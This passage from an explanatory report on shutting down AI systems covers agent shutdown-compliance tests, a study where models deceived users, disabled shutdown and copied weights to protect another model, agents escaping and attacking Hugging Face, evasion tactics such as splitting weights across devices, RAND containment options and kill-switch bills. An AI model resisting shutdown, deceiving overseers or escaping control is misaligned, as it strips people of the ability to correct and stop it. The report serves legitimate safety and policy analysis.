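| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, the models that ignored false requests most reliably also tended to ignore real ones. Fable 5, the clearest example, almost never obeyed a false request but ignored nearly a quarter of the real ones. An agent that stops for anybody is easy to sabotage, so developers have good reason to make agents suspicious of commands from unknown senders. But they also need to give agents a way to recognise who sent a command, so that agents don't ignore the developers' own orders.

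In about 61% of the failures in the developers' sessions, the agent did not comply even though it had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some agents said that the task came first or that they wanted to submit work that was nearly done. When told to stop because of a spending limit, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". These stated reasons resemble the coffee argument, though they may not be what caused the behaviour.

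Agents also seldom said that they were refusing. In the tests without signatures, 77% of the agents that failed to comply kept working without objecting, so an operator who waited for an objection would have missed most of them.

Small failure rates matter when there are many agents. If each of 1,200 agents, about the number in the Hugging Face incident, independently had a 0.3% chance of ignoring an order, three or four would continue on average, and the chance that all of them stopped would be about 3%. In practice, copies of one model in similar situations will often react alike, so an order might stop all of them or leave a large group running. Biyani and colleagues also measured only the reply to a request, so their results cannot show how hard an agent would work to stay on if somebody then tried to force it off.

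A system that supervises others may also fail to stop them. Rogelberg describes a working paper from two University of California campuses, in which researchers gave seven models a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. All seven acted to protect that model. Between them, they deceived the user, disabled the shutdown mechanism and copied the other model's weights elsewhere. The situations were artificial, but the results are a reason not to rely on one AI system to report that another needs to be stopped.

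### Stopping a system that is willing to stop

Even if the system in the opening example were perfectly corrigible, the engineer's order would stop only the copy that received it. Other copies might be running in several data centres, and each would have to receive the order too. OpenAI took ten days to find every version it meant to shut down in July, even though they were all on its own machines.

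Delegation increases the number of agents that must be stopped. If the main agent has given work to three helpers, each of them has three helpers, and each of those has three more, 40 agents are at work. Suppose the main agent stops and passes on the order, every helper that receives it does the same, and each message has a 95% chance of getting through. On average, about five agents will still be running because the order never reached them. About four of those will be at the lowest level, where the engineer is least likely to know they exist.

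*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares how different systems are stopped. Anyone can halt an escalator with one button, but a process plant has to shut down in sequence, and a railway has to coordinate stops across a network. Agents are harder still to stop, because control is divided among many parties and a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained. Where a stop would have been possible, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, while for informational and economic harms the missing element was mostly legal or institutional.

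Stopping at the wrong moment can also do harm. An agent that halts while moving patient records between two databases may leave some records in neither. It would have to finish or reverse the transfer first, and from outside, that delay looks much like an excuse not to stop. The harm is greater when services depend on the system, as with the hospitals that could no longer work without theirs. A developer may also be unable to limit the stop to the users who pose the problem. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two models, the company withdrew the models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality.

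In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, who runs a security company, calls a universal kill switch "near impossible" and compares it to shutting down the internet globally. He is right about AI as a whole, because many organisations run many different models. Anthropic's withdrawal suggests that a single developer can much more easily stop a model that runs only on computers it can cut off. Proposed kill-switch laws mostly concern this narrower ability.

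IT Brew's other interviewees recommend measures that don't depend on an agent's cooperation. An organisation can list all its agents, give each its own identity and permissions, and send their requests through a gateway that monitors for unusual activity. It can also issue passwords that expire. If each password lasted an hour, the five forgotten helpers would lose access within an hour after the organisation stopped issuing new ones, even if nobody had found the helpers. Expiring passwords don't stop an agent from running, and they don't block one that has taken other credentials, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

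### The stand-down drill

*Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* (Homeland Security Newswire, November 2026) proposes that organisations test shutdown before they rely on it. In a stand-down drill, an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer access its systems. The article recommends giving agents no access to real systems until they pass the drill, especially in national security and critical infrastructure.

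The drill has to cover the agent's harness (also called a scaffold) as well as the model, because the harness may keep carrying out commands after the model responds that it will stop. The organisation also has to test agents together, because a group can do things that no test of a single agent would reveal, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

Suppose the company in the opening example had held a drill before deployment. At 10:00 a manager tells the system to stop, and at 10:01 the main agent confirms that it has stopped. But the company's logs show that a helper placed its last order with a supplier at 10:47. The company would have learned that stopping the system takes 47 minutes, not one, and could have traced the delay to a helper that nobody had listed. A drill might also have exposed the fault in OpenAI's automatic stop before it failed on 20 September.

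Drills are less informative about whether an agent is willing to stop. By the earlier formula, 30 successful drills would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 10%, and a capable system might recognise a drill and behave well only while it lasts. The check on access does not depend on what the agent intends, because an engineer can try to use the agent's permissions after the company has revoked them. But the company can revoke only the permissions it issued, and only on machines where its revocation takes effect.

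## What could be done about a system running outside its developer's machines?

Once a system has copied itself to outside machines, its developer can no longer stop it by revoking passwords. But the copies still need processors, electricity and network connections, which other people control. The engineer in the opening example could ask a cloud company, a network operator or, in the worst case, a government to cut off one of these.

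### What a running system depends on

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced system would need to operate worldwide, roughly in order of how much harm shutting them down would do. The table adds how people could withdraw each one and what they would lose.

| Dependency | How people could withdraw it | Cost to people |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Close an account, or shut down a cluster or a whole cloud region | Other customers on the same machines lose service |
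| Networks | Disconnect a machine, a region or a country | Payments and communications stop, and an outage of days could break supply chains |
| Autonomous robots | Disable or recall them | The work they had taken over stops |
| Factories | Halt production of chips, robots and spare parts | Shortages that get worse over time |
| Power | Disconnect a building, a region or a national grid | Water, food storage and medical equipment fail |

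These measures take effect at very different speeds. A data centre without mains power stops when its backup generators run out of fuel, whereas a system cut off from factories can run for years before its hardware wears out. Cutting the network stops copies from spreading or coordinating, but every existing copy keeps running. A single copy may also keep running locally with only some of the five.

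The harm caused by a shutdown depends mostly on how precisely people can target the machines the system is using. Disconnecting one building harms few people, but somebody has to know that the system is running only there. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, so even a system that has never escaped runs in more than one place. Gruetzemacher thinks governments may have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately if nobody can tell which machines a system is using.

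### RAND's three global options

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer, a scientist at the think tank RAND, assumes that a hostile system has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He examines three measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with global effect. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, so his pessimistic conclusions do not apply to a system that people can still locate.

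The first measure is to release defensive AI tools, of which Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would be self-replicating programs that spread to the same computers as the hostile system and use up their processing power on useless calculations. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the system and delete them. Both would have to break into computers, and the vermin would also have to adapt quickly enough to survive the system's attempts to remove them. A kill switch would let people remove the vermin afterwards, but the hostile system might find it and use it first.

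A hunter/killer AI would have one advantage over its target, because people could give it whole data centres while the target had to scavenge for computers. But it may need as much independence as its target to win, and people might then lose control of it too. The forum essay *Option control* discusses a stronger claim, that only another superintelligent agent can stop a superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive advantage. If that is true, people can use this measure only after solving the problem that caused the emergency. The hunter might also refuse its task, as the models in the University of California experiments did when their task would have shut down another model. Vermeer still considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two measures, though highly speculative.

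The second measure is to shut down the internet. Vermeer examines three ways to do it.

| Target | What would happen | Who would have to act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing, the announcements by which networks tell each other where to send data | Most of the internet would become unreachable | Nearly all of the largest network operators at once, most of them probably outside the US | Automatic systems might reverse the change, and the AI might set up other routes |
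| The domain name system, which turns names into numerical addresses | Most name lookups would fail after about a day | The 12 organisations that run the root servers, nine of them based in the US | The AI could use numerical addresses directly |
| Exchange points and undersea cables | Traffic would slow severely and some regions might lose their connection | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Private links and satellites would remain |

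The domain name system is the easiest of the three for the US government to reach, but it exists because people remember names better than numbers. Shutting it down would therefore harm the defenders more than the AI system, which could use numerical addresses directly. Computers also keep local copies of the addresses they use, so the shutdown would take about a day to have its effect, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed less than 13 hours to take over several groups of servers.

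Physical disconnection would be harder for the system to get round. There are more than 1,500 internet exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer considers it impossible to disconnect them all in time, but he estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would disrupt a significant majority of traffic. Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, notes that a shutdown does not have to be complete to be disruptive, although the system would probably continue to spread. None of these methods removes any copies of the system, and people would have to organise the removal without the internet.

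The last resort is to explode a nuclear weapon high above the ground, producing an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that induces high voltages in wires. 112.ua's *Rand Corporation on the AI disaster response plan* gives the precedent of the American Starfish Prime test of 1962, in which the pulse damaged streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away. The field can reach 50,000 volts per metre, which would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, and many data centres are built as solidly, so the pulse might damage the power grid more reliably than the computers.

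Each nuclear explosion would produce a strong electromagnetic field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. They would have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover, and nobody knows how long that takes. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer adds that the pulse must damage the system more than it damages people's ability to fight back. If the system had shielded robots or stored backups, people would have destroyed their own power and communications with little effect on the system.

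Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop a system that has spread worldwide, which makes prevention essential. He also notes that having to act alone and at short notice rules out many options. If governments had agreed in advance who would disconnect what, they could take many smaller national and local measures together.

### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher's framework for planning such measures begins with the cause of the incident. In an accidental loss of control, no system is trying to escape. For example, trading agents might react to one another so quickly that they drain a market before anyone can intervene, and separating them would end the problem. In an adversarial loss of control, a system works against the people trying to stop it, so it will adapt to whatever they do.

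For accidents he recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and are quick to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves its safe range. For adversarial incidents he recommends a series of increasingly severe measures. Officials authorise each measure and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. More severe measures need approval from higher levels of government.

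Both approaches have three classes of severity.

| Class | Circuit breakers for accidents | Escalating measures against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one facility | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, points where a person has to approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdown orders from regulators, splitting up national networks, limits on computing power | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an international response |
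| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting infrastructure links across borders | Shutdown of power and production despite catastrophic harm |

The operators' responses in 2026 were all class 0, since they stopped the agents by ending runs and isolating machines. Gruetzemacher expects a large jump from class 0 to class 1, because a system that has spread beyond one data centre is unlikely to be in only two or three. A class 2 response would probably affect billions of people through the loss of food, water and medical care, so he reserves it for cases where humanity is about to lose control permanently.

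Circuit breakers also have to fail safe, so that a broken breaker disconnects the system. The automatic stop that failed at OpenAI on 20 September left the system running. In a fail-safe version, the monitor would have to renew the agent's permission every few minutes, so the agent would lose access if the monitor crashed or someone tampered with it. Some work would be lost whenever the monitor failed for an innocent reason.

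The framework is weakest when people must choose between the two approaches. Gruetzemacher accepts that he does not explain how to tell an accident from an attack during detection. Suppose a hostile system causes a cascade of failures between trading agents to hide its own activity. Officials who mistook this for an accident would reset the breakers within hours and release the system. Treating an accident as an attack might keep a market closed for weeks. Circuit breakers also do not suit the slow form of accidental loss, in which people come to depend on AI over years, because disconnecting the AI does not help a hospital whose staff have forgotten their old methods.

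### Why containment alone resets the clock

If even one copy survives a shutdown, it can spread again once people restore power and networks. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, each able to make one more every day, and engineers remove 999 during a shutdown. After the networks come back, the number of copies doubles daily, reaching 1,024 after ten days. Removing 99.9% of the copies therefore delays the spread by ten days. The delay is useful if engineers fix the weaknesses that let the system spread, but the system may also have learned from its first attempt.

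Finding every copy is hard, even with a careful search. If a system has hidden 50 copies and the search has a 99% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all of them is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Gruetzemacher describes a system that splits its weights among many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that reads the news and reassembles the system when the emergency seems to be over. The system would run very slowly on such devices, but it might only need to run long enough to rent a faster machine.

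Gruetzemacher discusses several ways to make the removal more reliable. Computers could restart in a safe mode with limited functions until engineers had checked them. Hunter/killer AI might be more useful here than during containment, when a network or power shutdown would cut off what the system depends on more quickly. The surest method is to leave some containment in place indefinitely, for example by restoring power but not networks, and to replace the network and computing equipment before reconnecting. He doubts that any society would do this unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival, because a surviving system would probably avoid drawing attention and people without working networks would see no reason to go on suffering.

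Containment does more harm the longer the search continues, so recovery has to begin under pressure. A government may need to feed people without normal supply chains before it can repair anything. Gruetzemacher would also judge a recovery by more than its speed. If officials restored the power grid quickly but kept emergency powers permanently, the AI would be back under human control, but the public would have lost control to the officials.

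### Do physical limits protect people?

Gruetzemacher rejects the assumption that a superintelligent system can get round anything, which would make all these measures look hopeless. The argument draws on RAND work by Edward Geist and Alvin Moon (2025), who looked for things that no computer can do, however intelligent. If defences depend on such a limit, people do not have to outsmart the system. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* gives chaos as an example. In a chaotic process, uncertainty about individual atoms eventually grows enough to affect visible events, so even a perfect reasoner could not predict them far ahead. A commenter on the forum version replies that a system could fall well short of omniscience and still have ample room to surpass humans.

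Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, try to turn such limits into defences. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. If AIvan can find keys stored on a computer, Alice and Bob move the keys offline. If it can break ordinary encryption, they end up using a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and is used only once. Every possible message of that length then fits the encrypted text equally well, so no amount of computing power reveals the right one.

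AIvan can still try to persuade Alice to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater count this as progress, because the attempt may fail and Alice may report it. Requiring several people to agree makes persuasion harder still. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of persuading any one guard and moves to another site at the first refusal. Suppose also that half of the guards who refuse raise the alarm.

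| Guards who must agree | Chance of success at each site | Chance of success somewhere before an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 46% |
| 2 | 9% | 17% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 5% |

The calculation assumes that the guards decide independently. If an argument that persuades one guard would persuade all of them, three guards are no better than one.

Gruetzemacher applies the same approach to what a system needs to survive. Robots could require regular signed authorisation from computers that people control, enforced by a hardware check that no software can override. Power stations could have physical shutdown switches and require two people on site to restart them. A system might then escape, spread and do great damage, but it could not keep its robots running or prevent people from cutting its power. Recovery would be possible, though extremely costly. In a forum comment, Azulay compares safeguards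 to a handicap in chess, where a weak player can beat a far stronger program that starts without its queen. He remains pessimistic, because it is hard to foresee how a much smarter opponent would evade people's plans. Unlike the chess program, an AI system might also persuade people to remove its handicap.

Defenders also face a mathematical limit, because no checker can tell for every program whether it will ever do harm. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues this from computability theory. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could then write a program that first runs an arbitrary calculation and does harm only if the calculation finishes. The checker's answer would reveal whether the calculation ever finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every calculation. This rules out containment that relies on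 predicting everything a system might do, but not measures that require no prediction, such as cutting the power to a building.

### Would the system act before the measures were ready?

The forum essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* objects that many of the safeguards RAND recommends have already failed against human attackers. The Stuxnet computer worm reached Iranian nuclear equipment that had no internet connection. A shielded room does not help if somebody inside agrees to carry a message out. The essay also cites a game in which Yudkowsky played an AI and often persuaded a human gatekeeper to release it.

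These examples show weaknesses in how people used the safeguards, but no breach of the physical limits. Stuxnet most likely crossed the air gap on a USB stick, not through a signal. This distinction does not help defenders much, because they need safeguards that people will use correctly every day, in every power station and robot factory. Yudkowsky's games are weaker evidence, because the gatekeepers stood to lose only money and did not need anyone else's agreement.

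The objection about time is more serious. The essay argues that hardening could take years, which is too long in a fast or even moderate takeoff. The correction windows calculated earlier ran from six weeks to 32 months, so a government that started replacing robot hardware at the first sign of trouble would probably finish too late.

A hostile system that could plan ahead would also notice defences being built. Suppose it has a 30% chance of taking control this year, but only a 5% chance once power stations have switches it cannot override. Its best option is to act before the switches are ready, or to persuade officials that they are too expensive. It would have had little to gain by acting early if people had installed the switches while the best systems had almost no chance of succeeding. Gruetzemacher expects strong defences to deter such systems, but his argument applies to defences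 that already exist. While defences are unfinished, the system has a reason to act before people complete them. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, similarly warn that containment may not work if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

The essay still supports trying to harden infrastructure, because this would protect people from any dangerous system, including those deliberately built by criminals or a hostile state, which alignment research at a leading company does not address.

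### When is a shutdown worth its cost?

Officials may have the means to shut a system down without knowing whether it is dangerous enough to justify the harm. Suppose that a shutdown costs C for certain and always works. If they wait, they risk a loss L with probability p. Waiting then costs p × L on average, so a shutdown is worthwhile when

p × L > C, or p > C/L.

If a shutdown would do a hundredth of the harm of the catastrophe it might prevent, officials should act once the catastrophe is more than 1% likely. At a 1% likelihood, 99 of every 100 shutdowns would turn out to be unnecessary, and all 100 together would do as much harm as the one catastrophe they prevented. A high rate of false alarms therefore does not mean that officials are overreacting.

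A shutdown may fail, as Vermeer's doubts suggest, so the threshold needs correcting. If a shutdown works with probability s, it prevents an average loss of p × s × L, and the threshold rises to C/(s × L). The table uses invented costs, with a possible loss of 1,000.

| Measure | Cost | Chance that it works | Act if the danger is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down one cloud region | 1 | 50% | 0.2% |
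| Disconnect a country's networks | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| Shut down a country's power | 400 | 80% | 50% |
| The same, with food and medical supplies prepared | 200 | 80% | 25% |

Preparation halves the threshold for a power shutdown but does not make the shutdown more effective. Gruetzemacher argues for this kind of resilience partly because leaders will be more willing to act if they know people can survive the outage.

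Suppose that a real escape happens once in ten years and an alarm detects it 95% of the time. The alarm also goes off falsely once a month, or 120 times in ten years. The chance that any particular alarm is real is then 0.95/120.95, or about 0.8%. That is high enough to justify shutting down one cloud region, but far too low to justify disconnecting a country.

An independent check could help officials decide whether to disconnect the country's networks. If it confirms 90% of real alarms and 5% of false ones, a confirmed alarm has a 12.5% chance of being real, which is high enough to justify disconnection. But if the system spreads during the check, so that disconnection would work only 35% of the time instead of 50%, the probability needed to justify it rises to 14.3% and disconnection is no longer worthwhile. Officials can avoid this by shutting down the cloud region at the first alarm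 and doing the check while the system is confined, which is the best argument for a ladder of measures.

Gruetzemacher similarly proposes that the damage needed to trigger a class of measures should roughly match the damage those measures would do. This rule works badly if officials count only the damage so far. A system that has quietly copied itself to a dozen countries has done almost no damage, but the expected loss may already be enormous.

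The formula works poorly in the most extreme cases. If shutting down the world's power would kill 5% of people and the system would otherwise kill everyone, the threshold is 5%, counting only people alive now. If future generations count too, it falls close to zero, and a faint suspicion would justify hundreds of millions of deaths. Gruetzemacher instead demands extremely high confidence before a class 2 shutdown, although he concedes that nobody may be able to get it quickly. One reason to side with him is that C rises after a false alarm, because people who have used up their food reserves might not survive another shutdown. A 5% threshold tolerates 19 unnecessary shutdowns for every necessary one, which makes no sense if a society might survive only one.

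Even shutdowns that cause little disruption become less useful if nearly all of them are unnecessary. Staff may start to ignore the alarms or build ways around them, and a hostile system could set off alarms deliberately to encourage this. Setting the threshold in advance helps, because nobody is yet tired of alarms or afraid of being blamed for one. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Without a threshold, officials would have to estimate all four quantities during the incident, while the chance that a shutdown would still work was falling.

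## Who can order a shutdown, and how soon would they know one is needed?

The engineer in the opening example could shut down her company's servers, but she could not make a cloud company abroad close an account. As a system spreads, the decision to shut it down falls to people with broader authority, who know less about the system and usually learn of the problem later.

### Who holds the decision today

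| Who decides | What they can order today | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's on-call staff | End a run, revoke access, isolate machines | Their power stops at the company's own machines and accounts |
| Developer's executives | Pause training or withdraw a model from every customer | They lose revenue and may fall behind rivals |
| Developer's board | Overrule or replace the executives | It learns most of what it knows from those executives |
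| California | No emergency shutdown | The legislature would have to create the power |
| US federal government | Restrict who may use a model, as it did with Anthropic in June | Congress has passed no law on shutting down AI systems |
| European Commission | Make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the EU | The power concerns models on the market, so it fits internal use poorly |
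| Several governments together | Nothing, unless each uses its own powers | No international body can give the order |

OpenAI's on-call staff advised on 27 June that there was no need to stop the run that later led to the attack on Hugging Face. Executives might have judged the danger differently, but someone has to bring the decision to them first. A board outranks both, but it can find its authority hard to use. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. A board that ordered a very expensive shutdown might meet similar resistance, although the 2023 dispute had nothing to do with a rogue system.

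### How soon a government would hear

No US federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). California's SB 53 and the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI already set deadlines for reporting them, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027.

The table applies these deadlines to two of the correction windows used earlier. It assumes that the developer notices the first sign of trouble at once and then takes all the time the rule allows.

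| Rule | Deadline | Time left in a 6-week window | With a 13-hour window, the report comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, most incidents | 15 days | 27 days | 14.5 days too late |
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 41 days | 11 hours too late |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 39 days | 2.5 days too late |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach, including self-exfiltration | 5 days | 37 days | 4.5 days too late |
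| EU code, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 40 days | 1.5 days too late |

Under any of these deadlines, a government would have some time left in a six-week window but none in a 13-hour one. Much shorter deadlines are possible. Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical information infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour.

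The reporting deadline starts running only when the developer knows about the incident. If the developer took 28 days to notice, as OpenAI probably did with the public wiki, a report 15 days later would arrive on day 43, one day after a six-week window had closed. With a 72-hour deadline, the report would arrive by day 31, leaving 11 days in the window.

The developer also has to recognise the event as one it must report. If the reporting period had started with OpenAI's alert on 27 June, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, eleven days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and a 15-day deadline on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. But staff who saw no reason to stop the run would probably not have reported it to a regulator.

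SB 53 sets a high bar for reportable incidents, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, defined by outcomes such as 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. In the opening example, the rented computers alone would not qualify. The edited logs might, if the company's lawyers agreed that they showed such a risk. The EU code is better suited to the early stage, before any visible harm, because it specifically names self-exfiltration.

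### The shutdown proposals of 2026

American politicians put forward three main proposals for emergency shutdowns in 2026. None was law at the start of December.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | The developer | State officials |
| When | After a covered incident | When the developer decides | On compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control |
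| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | – | 48 hours |
| Status | In a House committee | Blocked from quick passage in the Senate | Awaiting legislation |

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The draft is dated 13 July, so they had written it before the public knew of the attack.

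The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model, cut off all users or suspend particular accounts. Regulators would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability or moving dependent services to an earlier version. Moving to an earlier version would help the hospitals in the earlier example, which could not go back to working by hand.

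After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take measures proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other forensic review. The order would stay in force even if the company asked the Secretary to reconsider it. A company that defied the order could face a penalty of $20 million a day, about 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company covered.

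Rep. Ted Lieu argues that the federal government needs "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). Agreeing on a legal process in advance means at least one less argument during an emergency. The Secretary could also act before any great harm, because covered incidents include interfering with a shutdown instruction and hiding activity from monitors. If a model edited its own logs in real use, that would therefore count as a covered incident even if no one had died.

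However, the bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and that the attack began inside a test with an unreleased OpenAI model. The exclusion spares companies from reporting misbehaviour they deliberately provoke in a laboratory, but it works badly when an agent in a test attacks a real company. An amendment could instead define covered incidents by where their effects occur. The revenue and customer requirements leave a second gap, since a developer might use an AGI system internally for months before selling it.

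Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends in January. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Lieu will chair their House caucus in the new Congress, so a new version may have better prospects if this one lapses. But Donald Trump would still be president, and he has rejected calls for new AI regulation. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan laws but considers their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

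Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could mean more delay. Paul's objection is a good reason to define the covered systems narrowly, as Lieu and Moran do with their cost and revenue thresholds, but a weaker reason to have no requirement at all.

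California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down completely. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies and outside experts to recommend changes to the law, including ways to require a kill switch and have independent organisations verify that it works. The order did not itself require companies to install a kill switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

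The resulting report, published in November, proposes letting state officials order an immediate shutdown. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Anadolu news agency, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. A company would have to obey at once but could ask a court to suspend the order. Afterwards, the state's emergency services office would investigate and update its safety guidance.

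CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the shutdown power as a backstop for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system. Developers would also have to show that they can shut down their models, which would test the switch before it was needed. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, but Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign or veto them. Congress could also limit the plan through the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill that, as introduced, would stop states from adding new obligations on audits and incident reports. Its Democratic sponsor has since outlined a version that would keep more protective state rules.

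### Abuse, false alarms and attacks on the switch

Whoever can order a shutdown may do so at the wrong time, because the costs of shutting down and of waiting fall on different people. Suppose a shutdown would cost a company $100 million and prevent a catastrophe costing society $100 billion. By the earlier formula, the shutdown is worthwhile if the catastrophe is more than 0.1% likely. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $10 billion, its own threshold is 1%, so it has a financial reason to keep the system running when the probability of catastrophe is between 0.1% and 1%. This incentive is the main weakness of Kennedy's bill.

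An official who loses nothing from a shutdown may order one too readily, and officials could threaten to close a company's main product to punish it for something else. The Kill Switch Act counts any pursuit of an unintended goal outside testing as a loss-of-control scenario, which could cover many ordinary faults. The Secretary would be the first to judge a company's appeal, and an appeal left unanswered for five days would count as refused. A federal appeals court could review the order, and the Secretary would have to report to Congress, but a company could lose its customers before either had any effect. California's higher standard of evidence and its duty to lift the order offer better protection against abuse, but they also allow more argument while the time to act is running out.

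The graduated measures in the Kill Switch Act would make false alarms less disruptive, because an official could slow a model down for a few hours before deciding whether to switch it off. However, the bill lets regulators decide whether to require these measures.

If officials can shut down a model remotely, a criminal or hostile state could use the same switch to cut off every service that depends on the model, and a misaligned system would have a reason to disable the switch. Requiring two officials to agree makes misuse harder but may delay a real shutdown. Suppose that three officials hold keys, an attacker has a 5% chance of obtaining each key, and each official has a 90% chance of being reachable within an hour. If these chances are independent, requiring two keys instead of one lowers the attacker's chance of success from about 14% to 0.7%, but raises the chance that too few officials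 can be reached within an hour from 0.1% to 2.8%.

| Keys needed | Chance that an attacker gets enough | Chance that officials can act within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 14% | 99.9% |
| Any two | 0.7% | 97% |
| All three | 0.01% | 73% |

Requiring any two keys slows a shutdown order only slightly and greatly improves security, provided that the officials do not store their keys in the same place or depend on the same telephone network. None of this helps if the company cannot carry out the order because copies of the system are running on machines it does not control.

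### What officials did in RAND's exercises

In a 2025 RAND study of government preparedness, Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Detection relied on pre-deployment tests and developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. Openly available models were even harder to monitor because anyone can modify and run them. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, track large amounts of computing power and consider mandatory incident reports. They also recommend that developers set escalation rules and practise them regularly. The reporting laws implement part of this advice, but officials still depend on developers for nearly all the evidence.

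*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise in which participants played the senior members of the National Security Council and had to advise the president on such decisions. RAND ran the exercise four times from spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

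In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

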